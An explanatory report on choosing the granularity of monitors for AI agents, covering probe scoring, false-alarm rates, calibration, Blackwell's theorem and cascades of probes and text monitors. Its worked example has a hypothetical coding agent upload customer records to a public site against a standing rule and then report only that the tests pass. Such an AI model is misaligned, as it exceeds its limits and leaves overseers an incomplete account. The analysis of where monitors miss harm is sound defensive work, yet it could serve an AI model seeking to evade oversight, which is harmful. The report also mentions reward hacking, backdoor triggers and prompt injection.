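# Choosing the granularity of monitoring and interpretability signals for AI systems

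## What monitors read and how fine their judgements can be

Monitoring an AI system means watching what it does while it works, so that a person or another program can step in when something goes wrong. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places monitoring between audits of a model before its release and investigations that reconstruct an incident afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside alignment of the model itself, sandboxes that confine it, and blocking safeguards.

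Most of the systems that need monitoring are agents built on language models. A language model reads text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a command for a computer to run. The tool's output then joins the conversation, and the next step begins. A trace is the full record of one session, including its messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results.

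People cannot read all the traces, so software reads them first. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports that one investigation of cybersecurity incidents at the AI company Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts. A monitor scores the agent's behaviour or internal state and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its builder must decide how finely it should look. The US standards agency NIST (2026) calls common terminology for monitoring deployed AI "nascent", and the word "granularity" covers at least five separate choices. These are easier to tell apart with an example.

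### One session and four ways to watch it

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a nightly data export. The agent is allowed to edit the company's code, run commands and query the internal database, but it has a standing instruction not to move customer data off the company's network.

The agent takes 20 actions. In actions 1 to 10 it opens logs, runs tests and rewrites part of the export script. Action 11, which the rules allow, copies 5,000 customer records into a local file named fixture.tar.gz. Actions 12 and 13 try to load that file onto a test server and fail because the server cannot reach the internal network. Action 14 uploads the file to a public file-sharing site, where the test server can fetch it. Actions 15 to 19 run the tests again and tidy up. In action 20 the agent submits the new code and briefly reports that a changed date format had broken the export, that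 the script now handles it, and that all tests pass.

Only action 14 does harm, and nobody can fully undo it, since strangers may have copied the file before anyone deletes it.

A monitor that reads only the final output has nothing to find, because every sentence of the report is true. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes the general point that many agent failures are at most implicit in the final output but visible in the trajectory, the sequence of steps that led to it.

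A monitor of actions reads the 20 tool calls and their results. These include action 14, which uploads a file with an ordinary name. Developers often upload files, but this upload is harmful because of the instruction at the start of the trace and because action 11 put customer records in the file. A monitor that receives one action at a time must either let this upload pass or flag many innocent ones.

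Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Suppose that before action 14 it contains the line "the data rule is probably about production systems, and a public link is quickest". A monitor that reads this line doesn't have to infer what the file holds or whether the agent had overlooked the rule. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI organisations, recommends reading chains of thought for such signs of intent, but acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go undetected. For example, if the reasoning had been only "the server can't reach the file, so upload it", it would have added almost nothing to what the action already showed.

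Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. A session of 6,000 tokens produces 6,000 long lists of these numbers at every layer of the network, and a small classifier, or probe, can turn each list into a score. Suppose a probe is trained to respond when the model is working its way around a rule. Its score might stay low for 13 actions, rise over the 40 tokens in which the model weighs the data rule in its reasoning, and fall again. That score gives a very precise location before the upload happens, but a reviewer who receives it still has to find out which rule and which data were involved and whether anything happened. The score might also rise at action 2 if the agent opened a file about security policy.

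Text monitors, also called black-box monitors, read what the agent receives, writes and does, while activation monitors, or white-box monitors, read its activations. A text monitor is now usually another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes giving that model the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both as common practice. A firm that uses an agent's model through an API has fewer options, because it normally gets no activations and may get only a summary of the chain of thought.

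How well a monitor can judge an agent depends on the agent as well as the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. In that paper's account, a more capable monitor raises monitorability, and an agent whose reasoning is hard to follow lowers it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for how well people can tell from all the evidence they have what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

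### From activations to an alarm

A linear probe scores a token using its activations at one layer, which form a vector x of perhaps several thousand numbers. The probe has a vector θ of the same length, and the score is the dot product θ · x, the sum of the products of matching entries. Geometrically, θ is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the token's activations lie along it.

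There are several ways to find θ. The simplest takes the average activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracts the average over examples that do not. Goodfire's researchers built a direction for cheating this way from simple synthetic code examples, and *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does the same with passing and failing attempts at a problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's models, instead describes training a logistic regression or a small neural network on labelled sequences, for a practical reason: running a whole language model as a monitor on every request is expensive, while a probe reuses numbers that the monitored model has computed anyway. (Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels, and each of these features tends to respond to one recognisable concept.)

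That leaves 6,000 scores for a session, but people usually want a single score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the common ways to combine them, and the choice of method matters more than it may seem. Suppose ordinary tokens in the example score 0.05 and the 40 tokens about the data rule score 0.9.

- The mean over the session is about 0.056, hardly different from the 0.05 of a harmless session. The signal has drowned.
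- The maximum is 0.9, which is clear enough. But a harmless session with a single stray token at 0.95 would score higher still.
- The largest rolling mean, over a window of 40 tokens, is 0.9 for the harmful session and about 0.07 for the one with the stray token.
- The last token scores 0.05 here. Reading only that token is less foolish than it looks, since a language model computes each token's activations from the text before it, and some mark of an earlier event may persist.

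The window works so well here because its length happens to match the length of the event, but nobody knows the event's length beforehand. Softmax and attention probes don't need a fixed window. A softmax probe gives high-scoring tokens more weight in the sum, and an attention probe learns from examples how much weight to give each token.

A text monitor computes its score differently. In Pramod and colleagues' set-up, a language model rates suspicion on a scale from 1 to 10, and the monitor averages several of these ratings. Both kinds of monitor then raise an alarm only if the score is above the threshold.

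### Five choices in one word

The most familiar choice is how much of the trace the monitor judges at once. This can be a token, a sentence, an action, a chunk (a stretch that holds one request, action or explanation) or the whole trace. The monitor may read more than it judges. Pramod and colleagues separate the two by describing each monitor by its view (the part of the trace it reads), its cadence (the messages at which it gives a score) and its scoring function. One of their monitors reads the entire trace so far but judges only the agent's current action. In the invented session, such a monitor could connect action 14 with action 11 and still flag action 14.

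How often a monitor checks is a separate choice. *SentGuard* (2026), a paper on checking a reply while the model is still writing it, treats checking every token and checking only the finished response as the two extremes. Checking every token causes the least delay, but it takes one monitor call per token, and many of those calls cover half a sentence. Checking the finished response gives the monitor the full context, but too late to stop the response. *SentGuard* itself checks at sentence boundaries. The coding session would take 6,000 calls if the monitor checked every token, 20 if it checked every action and one if it checked only at the end.

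Monitors also differ in depth, meaning whether they read the final output, the actions, the chain of thought or the activations. Depth and fine timing don't require each other, though they are easy to confuse because probes routinely score every token. A probe can also give one verdict on a whole session, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that judges a reply token by token as the reply appears.

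Monitors also differ in how many kinds of problem they distinguish. Qwen3Guard classifies content as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used much more detailed labels in *AgentRx*, marking each failed agent run with its critical step and a category from a taxonomy of failures. A company can work out whom to alert from a label like "customer data left the network at action 14", but not from "suspicious session". With more categories, though, a monitor has fewer examples of each to learn from, and more cases fall on the border between categories.

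Coverage is the share of traffic that the monitor reads. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful sessions it reads, but reads only a random tenth of sessions, catches 8% of all harmful sessions. Coverage depends on how the monitor is deployed, so testing the monitor on a prepared set of traces can't measure it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) therefore asks developers to support two separate claims, that monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally and that they would detect a rogue agent. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the policy research institute GovAI, also points out that later filters can discard a transcript that a monitor has flagged, and recommends that companies publish how many synthetic attacks reach human review.

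### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the company runs 10,000 sessions, ten of them harmful, and its monitor gives each session one score. At some threshold the counts come out like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All sessions | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate, which papers call the false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 100 of 9,990, or about 1%. Even at these rates, only 8 of the 108 alarms are real, roughly one in fourteen, because harmless sessions are so much more numerous. A higher threshold might leave 5 real alarms and 10 false ones. Reviewers would then have only 15 alarms to check, but the monitor would miss half of the harmful sessions.

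Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the world but common in a benchmark built to study it, so any measure that depends on the mix of cases in a test is misleading. They set a maximum false alarm rate, which represents how many false alarms a company can handle, and report the recall a monitor achieves within that limit.

Many papers also report the AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC needs no threshold, so it is useful for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how well one will work at a given threshold. If every harmful session scores above 95% of the harmless sessions and below the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. But at a threshold that flags only 1% of the harmless sessions, the monitor catches none of the harmful ones.

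All these figures also depend on what counts as a case, which in the table is a session. The same monitor could raise an alarm for each action or request, and a 1% false alarm rate would then mean a different workload for the people on duty. The alarm unit is the unit for which one alarm leads to one interruption or review. It can differ from the stretch the monitor judges. For example, a probe can score every token but interrupt someone at most once per session.

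### What an alarm is for

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effects of the intervention. They distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects or halts single outputs before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, which addresses patterns over days or weeks and leads to changes in the system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists warning, pause, rollback and shutdown as possible responses to an alarm from an agent, but does not specify when to use each or how to set the threshold. The main decisions require quite different things from a monitor.

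- Stopping a stream of text. When the harm lies in the words themselves, say instructions for a weapon, the monitor has to judge tokens or sentences as they appear, within a fraction of a second. No person can take part.
- Blocking an action. The judgement on action 14 must come after the agent has composed the command and before the computer executes it. Anything finer than an action gains little, since half a command uploads nothing. The agent can wait a few seconds, though it may have to do so 20 times in a session.
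- Pausing a session. This can rest on an accumulation of weak signs over several actions, and a delay of a minute may be tolerable if the agent works slowly. A pause protects only against what has not yet happened. Rolling back would restore the export script, but it would not bring back the customer records.
- Sending the session to a reviewer. Hours may be acceptable here. What the reviewer needs is a place to look and a reason. With 20 actions a bare score for the session is a nuisance, and with 2,000 it is nearly useless.
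- Banning an account. The evidence usually spans many sessions, and the monitor has to separate a malicious user from a misbehaving agent. The engineer in the example asked for nothing improper, so a ban would punish the wrong party. Speed matters less than being right.
- Retraining a model or withholding it. The question here concerns how often a behaviour occurs and under what conditions. No single alarm has to be correct, provided that somebody knows the error rates well enough to correct the total. During training there are also quicker versions of this decision: Goodfire proposes using alarms to pause a run in which a model is cheating, and to find and repair the tasks that invite it.

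For the real-time decisions, a correct alarm can be worthless if it comes at the wrong moment. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes at the tool call that carries out the harmful goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside this window. In the coding session the window is narrow, running from the decision to use a public link to the upload itself. An alarm at action 11 comes too early and interrupts permitted work, while one at action 15 comes too late to block the upload. The later alarm is still good for a reviewer, because the company can delete the file and warn its customers that afternoon.

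### The trade-off

Finer judgements make it possible to catch a problem earlier and locate it more precisely. A monitor that scores every action can stop the upload, while one that scores the finished session can only report it. But the finer monitor needs more calls, and it has less evidence for each judgement because it scores each action without seeing the later ones. It also has more chances to be wrong. If the 1% false alarm rate in the table applied to each action instead of each session, 100 false alarms would become about 2,000, and either someone would have to handle them or the system would have to block that many harmless actions.

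Besides coming late, a coarse judgement can miss one incriminating line among thousands of ordinary ones in a long trace, as the session's mean score did. Choosing how deep inside the model to monitor involves a similar trade-off. Activations may show signs of a problem before the agent acts, and a probe can read them with little compute, but the probe doesn't explain its alarm, while a text monitor can quote the command that triggered its alarm.

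Designers often combine several points on this scale in a cascade, where a monitor that needs little compute reads everything and passes suspicious cases to more resource-intensive stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with activation probes, followed by a model's review, an agent's investigation, a further automated investigation and a human response. The later stages can be slow and thorough because few cases reach them, but they can't catch a harmful session that the first monitor misses.

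## What probability and decision theory say about finer signals

In an idealised setting, a single decision maker who gets a finer signal for free can't end up worse off. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in the early 1950s. Most of the trouble with fine-grained signals arises because real monitoring departs from his assumptions in several ways.

### Blackwell's theorem

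Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, treats any signal as an experiment with a set of possible outcomes, each of which has a probability in each state of the world. For a monitor, the states might be "harmful session" and "harmless session", and the outcomes might be its scores. Experiment P is more informative than experiment Q if, for any loss function, a decision maker using P can achieve every combination of expected losses across the states that they could achieve using Q.

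Nobody can check that definition directly, since it covers every conceivable decision. The theorem replaces it with a condition on the signals alone. P is more informative than Q exactly when someone could produce Q from P by adding noise or discarding detail, without knowing the true state. Economists call this garbling. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes it as Q = PM, where each row of P holds the outcome probabilities in one state, and M is a matrix of probabilities that turns outcomes of P into outcomes of Q. One direction is easy to prove, because anyone who has P can run it through M and then do whatever they would have done with Q. The converse is harder, and in his 1951 paper Blackwell proved it only for two states. He gave a general proof in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), after Sherman and Stein had covered signals with finitely many outcomes.

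Suppose a monitor sorts sessions into three levels of suspicion, with these probabilities:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless session | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Harmful session | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A coarser version merges medium and high into "suspicious". An alarm on every suspicious session then has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If the company can handle a false alarm rate of only 1%, the best it can do with the coarse version is to follow up a random tenth of the alarms, which lowers recall to 9%. With all three levels, it can follow up only the high scores and get a recall of 60% at the same 1% false alarm rate. A company that can handle a false alarm rate of 10% does equally well with either version.

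Many choices about granularity have this form. The highest of 20 action scores is a garbling of all 20, and the label "harmful" is a garbling of a label that also names the kind of harm. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which observing X and Y together is more informative than observing X alone. So actions together with the chain of thought are at least as informative as actions alone.

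But a smaller unit doesn't make a signal finer in Blackwell's sense. In the coding session from the previous section, a monitor that receives one action at a time gives 20 scores, while a monitor that reads the whole session gives one. Nobody could compute the session monitor's score from the 20, because none of them reflects the standing instruction about customer data. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, so the theorem doesn't rank them.

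Blackwell showed that when there are only two states, monitors can be compared by their rates of two kinds of error, here misses and false alarms. One monitor is more informative than another if its recall is at least as high at every false alarm rate. Suppose a probe catches 60% of harmful sessions at a 1% false alarm rate and 70% at a 10% rate, while a text monitor catches 30% and 95% at those same rates. Which monitor is better depends on how many false alarms the company can handle, so it can't be determined from a single figure for overall quality.

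A related result in the 1951 paper is that replacing one signal in a set with a more informative one never makes the set less informative, provided that the signals are independent once the true state is fixed. Monitors often violate this condition because they make the same mistakes. Adding a weak monitor that makes different mistakes from the existing ones can then help more than adding a strong monitor that makes the same mistakes.

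### Where the assumptions fail

Blackwell's decision maker knows how likely each outcome is in each state, but whoever builds a monitor has to estimate this from examples, which is harder when the signal is more detailed. Twenty actions with a yes-or-no flag on each can produce about a million different patterns. A few hundred labelled sessions are too few to learn how suspicious each pattern is, so in practice a rule that uses all the detail may do worse than a simple count of flags.

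The theorem also leaves out the cost of the signal and the effort of reading it. A swamped reviewer could ignore the surplus if ignoring information took no effort. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies what happens when it does. In the paper's model, an adviser chooses what to show a reader who finds information effortful to process, and the adviser cares about the reader's decision but not the reader's effort. Showing everything is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue. With several issues, the adviser can sometimes improve the decision by withholding information about one of them, so that the reader attends to the others. The follow-up paper, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), treats inattention as a garbling that the reader performs. This is consistent with Blackwell's account, since the full signal is still better than the garbled version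 the reader uses to decide.

Suppose a reviewer must work out whether customer data left the network and whether the engineer intended it. By analogy, twenty action scores could lead the reviewer to focus on the first question and neglect the second. The analogy draws on a result about ideally rational readers, and real reviewers may behave differently.

The monitored party may also react. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) analyses partners who work together repeatedly and see only a noisy sign of whether everyone is making an effort. They can punish suspected slacking, but the punishment hurts them all. The paper compares three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate (which makes the future matter more), a shorter period between the partners' choices, and a shorter delay before they receive the accumulated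 information. With noisy monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder when the rate is already low.

Noise triggers some punishments by mistake. If the partners receive their information every ten periods, they can agree to punish only when all ten signs were bad, which rarely happens while everyone works. If they receive it every period, a partner who sees one good sign can slack for the rest of the ten periods without being punished under that agreement.

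The analogy with AI monitoring holds when the monitored party learns the verdicts, can adjust to them and will face the monitor again, and when a mistaken response harms both sides. A person who keeps trying to misuse an agent through one account comes close. That person can learn which wordings pass from immediate blocks, but learns much less from a ban based on the whole day's requests. A model whose training uses the monitor's verdicts is in a similar position. The analogy fails for an agent that never learns its scores, and it is a poor guide to irreversible harm, such as the upload at action 14, where delay loses the only chance to block it. The result is also about when people receive information, so it gives no reason to record less. A company can score every action, keep the scores to itself and act on some of them later.

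Checks can change a run even when the agent isn't misbehaving. *Cadence* (2026) tests a monitor that inspects a coding agent at fixed intervals and writes guidance into the agent's context each time. The test used intervals of 3, 5, 9 and 15 steps on 300 programming tasks, 145 of which the agent had solved without monitoring. The best interval was different for those 145 tasks than for the rest, but whether the agent can solve a task without monitoring isn't known when the run starts.

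### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor makes n judgements during a harmless session, each with probability p of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of no alarm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works this out for p = 5%:

| Judgements in the session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
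| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

For a session of 20 judgements to have a 1% chance of a false alarm, each judgement's false-alarm probability p must satisfy (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.99. That makes p about 0.05%, one-twentieth of the session's target.

Assuming independence is convenient but usually wrong. Without that assumption, we can conclude only that the session's false alarm rate lies between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). It can't be below p, because the session has a false alarm whenever its first judgement is one. It can't exceed np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Gao points out that both limits are attainable. The rate is p if a false alarm on one judgement always comes with false alarms on all the others in the session, and np if no session ever has more than one.

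Monitors with the same error rate per action can give a reviewer who handles one session at a time very different workloads, depending on how the false alarms are correlated. At 1% per action, the 9,990 harmless sessions in the previous section produce 2,000 false alarms whatever the correlation. If false alarms occur on either every action in a session or none, they fall in 100 sessions, with 20 in each. If they are independent, they fall in about 1,820 sessions, and if no two occur in the same session, in about 2,000.

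Real errors probably tend to cluster, because an unusual session is often unusual throughout. A security team's authorised break-in test, for example, may look suspicious at every step. Clustering means that fewer sessions are interrupted, but the same few people are interrupted repeatedly. It also makes repeated judgements weaker evidence, since 20 alarms about one odd session may be little more informative than one. Clustering is most extreme for token scores, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context. The formula for independent errors is therefore close to useless for them. With a false alarm rate of 0.05% per token, it would predict an alarm in 95% of harmless sessions of 6,000 tokens.

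More judgements also give the monitor more chances to catch real harm if the harm is spread over many actions. In the coding session, all the harm is in the upload, so the monitor has only one good chance to catch it, while each of the other 19 judgements could stop the engineer unnecessarily.

The straightforward remedy is to measure false alarms over whole runs instead of using the formula. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if any step in it triggers an alarm, and chooses a single threshold for all steps on that basis. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), which aims to spot runs that will end in a wrong answer, takes the highest score from each successful run and sets the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it. The maximum already reflects any correlation between steps. The threshold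 has to be higher, though, because the highest of 20 ordinary scores tends to be well above a typical one, so action 14 has to stand out more before the monitor stops it.

### Letting the evidence accumulate

A monitor can also check every step but raise an alarm only on the accumulated evidence. One way to measure that evidence is to track the money of a hypothetical gambler who starts with $1 and bets at each action that the monitor will flag it, at odds that would be fair if the session were harmless. In a harmless session, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the session lasts. This follows from Ville's inequality, under which the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. An alarm at $20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for the whole session, no matter how often the monitor checks.

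*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor of this kind from simple rules, such as "the agent repeats an action and the tool call fails". Suppose a rule fires on a share p₀ of steps in runs that need no intervention. At each step the monitor divides the gambler's money by 1 − p₀ + p₀e^λ, and if the rule fires it also multiplies the money by e^λ, where λ sets the size of the bet. With p₀ = 5% and e^λ = 8, a step on which the rule fires multiplies the money by about 5.9, and any other step multiplies it by about 0.74. One flag at the start raises the money from $1 to about $5.90, which is too little to trigger an alarm, but two in a row raise it to about $35, which is enough.

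Accumulating evidence this way is better suited to a run that keeps going wrong than to one harmful act in an otherwise good session. After 13 quiet actions in the coding session, the gambler has about 2 cents left, and a flag on action 14 raises that to 12 cents. It would take four flags in a row to reach $20, and by then the file would long have been public. Other bets would change these figures, but not this conclusion.

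Chen and colleagues tested their monitor on the kind of failure it is suited to detect. On a set of programming tasks, with an agent built on a small model (Ministral 3 8B), stopping runs early saved 34.46% of the tokens and raised the precision of the agent's output from 18.33% to 21.59%. The false alarm rate was 13.64%, which may be acceptable when a false alarm wastes one cheap run but would be far too high for a monitor that wakes someone up.

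The choice of bets affects how quickly the evidence grows. Sadhuka and colleagues use the ratio of the probability of the scores so far in a failing run to their probability in a successful run. In failing runs, the logarithm of this ratio grows fastest on average among all such fair bets. But they have to estimate the ratio from examples, and Ville's inequality then no longer guarantees the false alarm rate, so they also offer a threshold set from the maxima of successful runs, as above. Schirmer and colleagues compared accumulating monitors with single-threshold monitors on mathematics problems. The accumulating monitors caught more of the wrong solutions but raised their alarms much later than the single-threshold monitors, which raised theirs about halfway through a solution. One version of the accumulating monitor, which relied on Ville's inequality, also exceeded its false alarm limit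 on one of the two models when the limit was tight.

### When harm is rare

Even a false alarm rate that applies to whole sessions can create more work than reviewers can handle. Suppose a company runs one million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and uses a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers need about 1,700 hours to find those 90 sessions.

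Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. Before the monitor reads a session, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 90 times as likely in a harmful session as in a harmless one (90% versus 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 111. A factor of 90 is strong evidence by most standards, but a flagged session is still probably harmless because so few sessions are harmful to begin with.

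Reducing false alarms therefore raises the share of real alarms far more here than improving recall does. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful sessions, that share would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Halving the false alarm rate would nearly double the original share. For half of the alarms to be real with the original recall, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms in a million sessions.

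### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To claim a false alarm rate of 1%, a company has to test the threshold on harmless cases, and there is a minimum number below which the claim can't be supported. Gao gives it as

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

where α is the false alarm rate that the company will accept and δ is the risk it will take that the threshold turns out worse than that. Sadhuka and colleagues arrive at the same minimum.

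The most cautious threshold the data can support is the highest score among the n harmless test cases. This threshold is too low only if none of the n scores is in the top α of all harmless scores, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this probability to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the bound.

At 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the company needs at least 59 harmless cases for α = 5%, 299 for α = 1%, and 2,995 for α = 0.1%. The minimum is roughly three divided by the false alarm rate, so the 0.009% in the previous example would require more than 33,000 cases.

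These numbers are smaller than one might expect, but the cases must be independent and counted in the alarm unit. Twenty actions from one session count as one session, and in Gao's view ten attempts at the same task may also count as one case. Dividing the traces more finely therefore doesn't produce more calibration data.

With the minimum of 59 cases, a single unusual harmless session can set the threshold so high that almost nothing exceeds it. More cases allow a lower threshold with the same guarantee. For a 5% limit, Gao could use the second-highest of 100 harmless scores, or the twelfth-highest of 372. With fewer than 59 cases, Gao's rule sets no finite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Its false alarm rate is then zero, which could be mistaken for success on a dashboard.

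A weaker guarantee needs less data. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish control with high probability, which the formula provides, from control on average over all the test sets the company might have drawn. Their rule for control on average needs at least 19 cases for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. But with control only on average, a company with an unlucky test set could have a false alarm rate well above the limit and not know it. They suggest the stricter guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there is enough data.

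Both guarantees assume that the sessions in use resemble the test cases. New users or tools can break that assumption. In one of Gao's tests, a threshold certified for a 10% false-alarm rate gave false alarms in almost 19% of harmless cases. The bound also doesn't cover recall, so a company could certify its threshold on 299 harmless sessions and still miss every harmful one.

### Can activations add anything?

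The argument so far applies to any kind of score. In one precise sense, reading a model's activations can't give information that its text doesn't contain, because with fixed weights the same input always gives the same activations. Let O be everything the model has read and written so far, A its activations, and Y whatever the monitor is trying to predict, such as a harmful action. Since O completely determines A, the activations carry no information about Y beyond what O already provides, which Gao writes as I(Y; A | O) = 0.

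Blackwell's theorem also applies to a model's activations, because they are a garbling of the input. Any rule that uses the activations is equivalent to one that runs the model on the input and then applies the original rule. An observer with the full input, a copy of the model and unlimited computing power can therefore do at least as well without a probe as with one.

No actual monitor can work out everything that its input determines. A large number determines its prime factors, but a person who can't factor it would still learn something from seeing them written down. Similarly, a text monitor may have all the relevant text and still not work out what the monitored model has worked out from it. A probe gets the result from the model's activations with very little extra computation. It may also need fewer training examples than a text classifier, if one direction in activation space already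 separates cases that the classifier would have to learn to tell apart.

Real monitors may also lack part of the input. A text monitor may receive a summary of the chain of thought or only the last few actions, while the activations depend on the full context. And a monitor without the model's weights can't do the calculation the ceiling depends on. Suppose two copies of a model give the same answers to ordinary requests, but someone has trained one to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Before the phrase appears, the text can't show which copy is running, but the activations might.

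Gao concludes that when a probe beats a text monitor, the result shows a limit of that particular monitor and doesn't establish that the probe has found a hidden intention no reader of the text could have inferred. This seems right, but it may not matter much to an operator, because a probe is worth having if it catches something that the text monitor they can afford misses. The distinction matters more when testing whether a probe has found such an intention. That test should compare the probe with a capable text monitor that has the same text at the same moment.

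However, a signal isn't worth using just because it takes little compute. Schirmer and colleagues tried replacing an external model that checks mathematical steps with the probabilities that the writing model assigns to its own words, which require no extra computation. With false alarms limited to around 30%, the external checker caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while the writing model's probabilities caught about half.

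### When a second look is worth buying

*Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors* works through an example of when to pay for a better signal. A probe costs $0.000001 per output, a text monitor costs $1, and an audit (a human review or some other safety measure) costs $20. A company can spend an average of $1 per harmless output. The average excludes harmful outputs because they are rare and false alarms make up much of the cost.

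If the text monitor reads everything, it uses up the whole budget. No money remains for audits, so the company stops nothing. If the company relies on the probe alone, the dollar pays for audits of 5% of harmless outputs. The best combination in the example lies in between:

- When the probe's score is very high, audit at once.
- When it is low, let the output through.
- When it falls in a middle band, buy the text monitor's opinion and decide on the two scores together.

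The middle band contains 19.6% of harmless outputs, so the text monitor costs about $0.196 per harmless output on average. The remaining $0.804 pays for audits of 4% of harmless outputs. The company does a fifth fewer audits but targets them better, and it catches 93.7% of harmful outputs.

The choice of what to audit follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For a given false alarm rate, auditing the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most harm. The likelihood ratio for a score or pair of scores is how common it is among harmful outputs divided by how common it is among harmless ones. The lemma doesn't determine which outputs deserve a second look, so the example uses the best band found by trying every band on a grid.

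Why the middle? A second look has value only if it could change what the company does. To put figures on this, suppose that a harmful output which gets through costs $1,000, that an audit always catches the harm, and that the text monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% in the band in question. Let q be the probability, given the probe's score, that the output is harmful. Then the expected costs are:

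| Choice | Expected cost | q = 0.1% | q = 2% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it through | $1,000q | $1.00 | $20.00 | $500.00 |
| Audit at once | $20 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Ask the text monitor, audit if it alarms | $3 + $116q | $3.12 | $5.32 | $61.00 |

Using the text monitor costs $1 for the call, $20 for each audit it triggers, and $1,000 for each harmful output it misses. This second look is the cheapest choice when q is between about 0.34% and 14.7%. Below that range, the call and its false alarms cost more than the expected harm they prevent. Above it, the text monitor's misses cost so much that going straight to an audit is cheaper.

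The million sessions from the base-rate example fit this pattern, if the same costs apply. A random session has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, which is far too low to justify a $1 check. After an alarm from the first monitor, the chance is 0.89%, which is high enough to justify the check. If the second monitor's errors are independent of the first's, it reduces the 9,999 false alarms to about 1,000 and keeps 81 of the 90 real ones. If it makes errors on the same sessions as the first, it removes hardly any false alarms, and the company learns very little from spending about $10,000.

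The result also depends heavily on prices. If the text monitor cost one cent instead of a dollar, the budget would cover running it on every output and auditing 4.95% of the harmless ones, so there would be little reason to ration it.

A reader objected that the likelihood ratios in the original example come from a limited set of past outputs, so they may be wrong for new outputs or for a model that adapts to the monitoring. The fitted rule can even audit an output with lower scores and pass one with higher scores. The author smoothed the estimates until this no longer happened, which reduced recall on the example's own data only from 93.79% to 93.19%, and recommended the smoother rule for real use.

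## Tests of text monitors: how much to show them and how often to ask

Text monitors usually detect more misuse when they can read more of a session, but they may then raise the alarm too early. The most detailed evidence comes from Pramod and colleagues, who tested 17 monitors on a benchmark of about 6,200 traces and recorded whether and when each monitor first raised an alarm.

### Two kinds of misuse and a window for each

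The benchmark covers two threats. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys it as though it came from the user.

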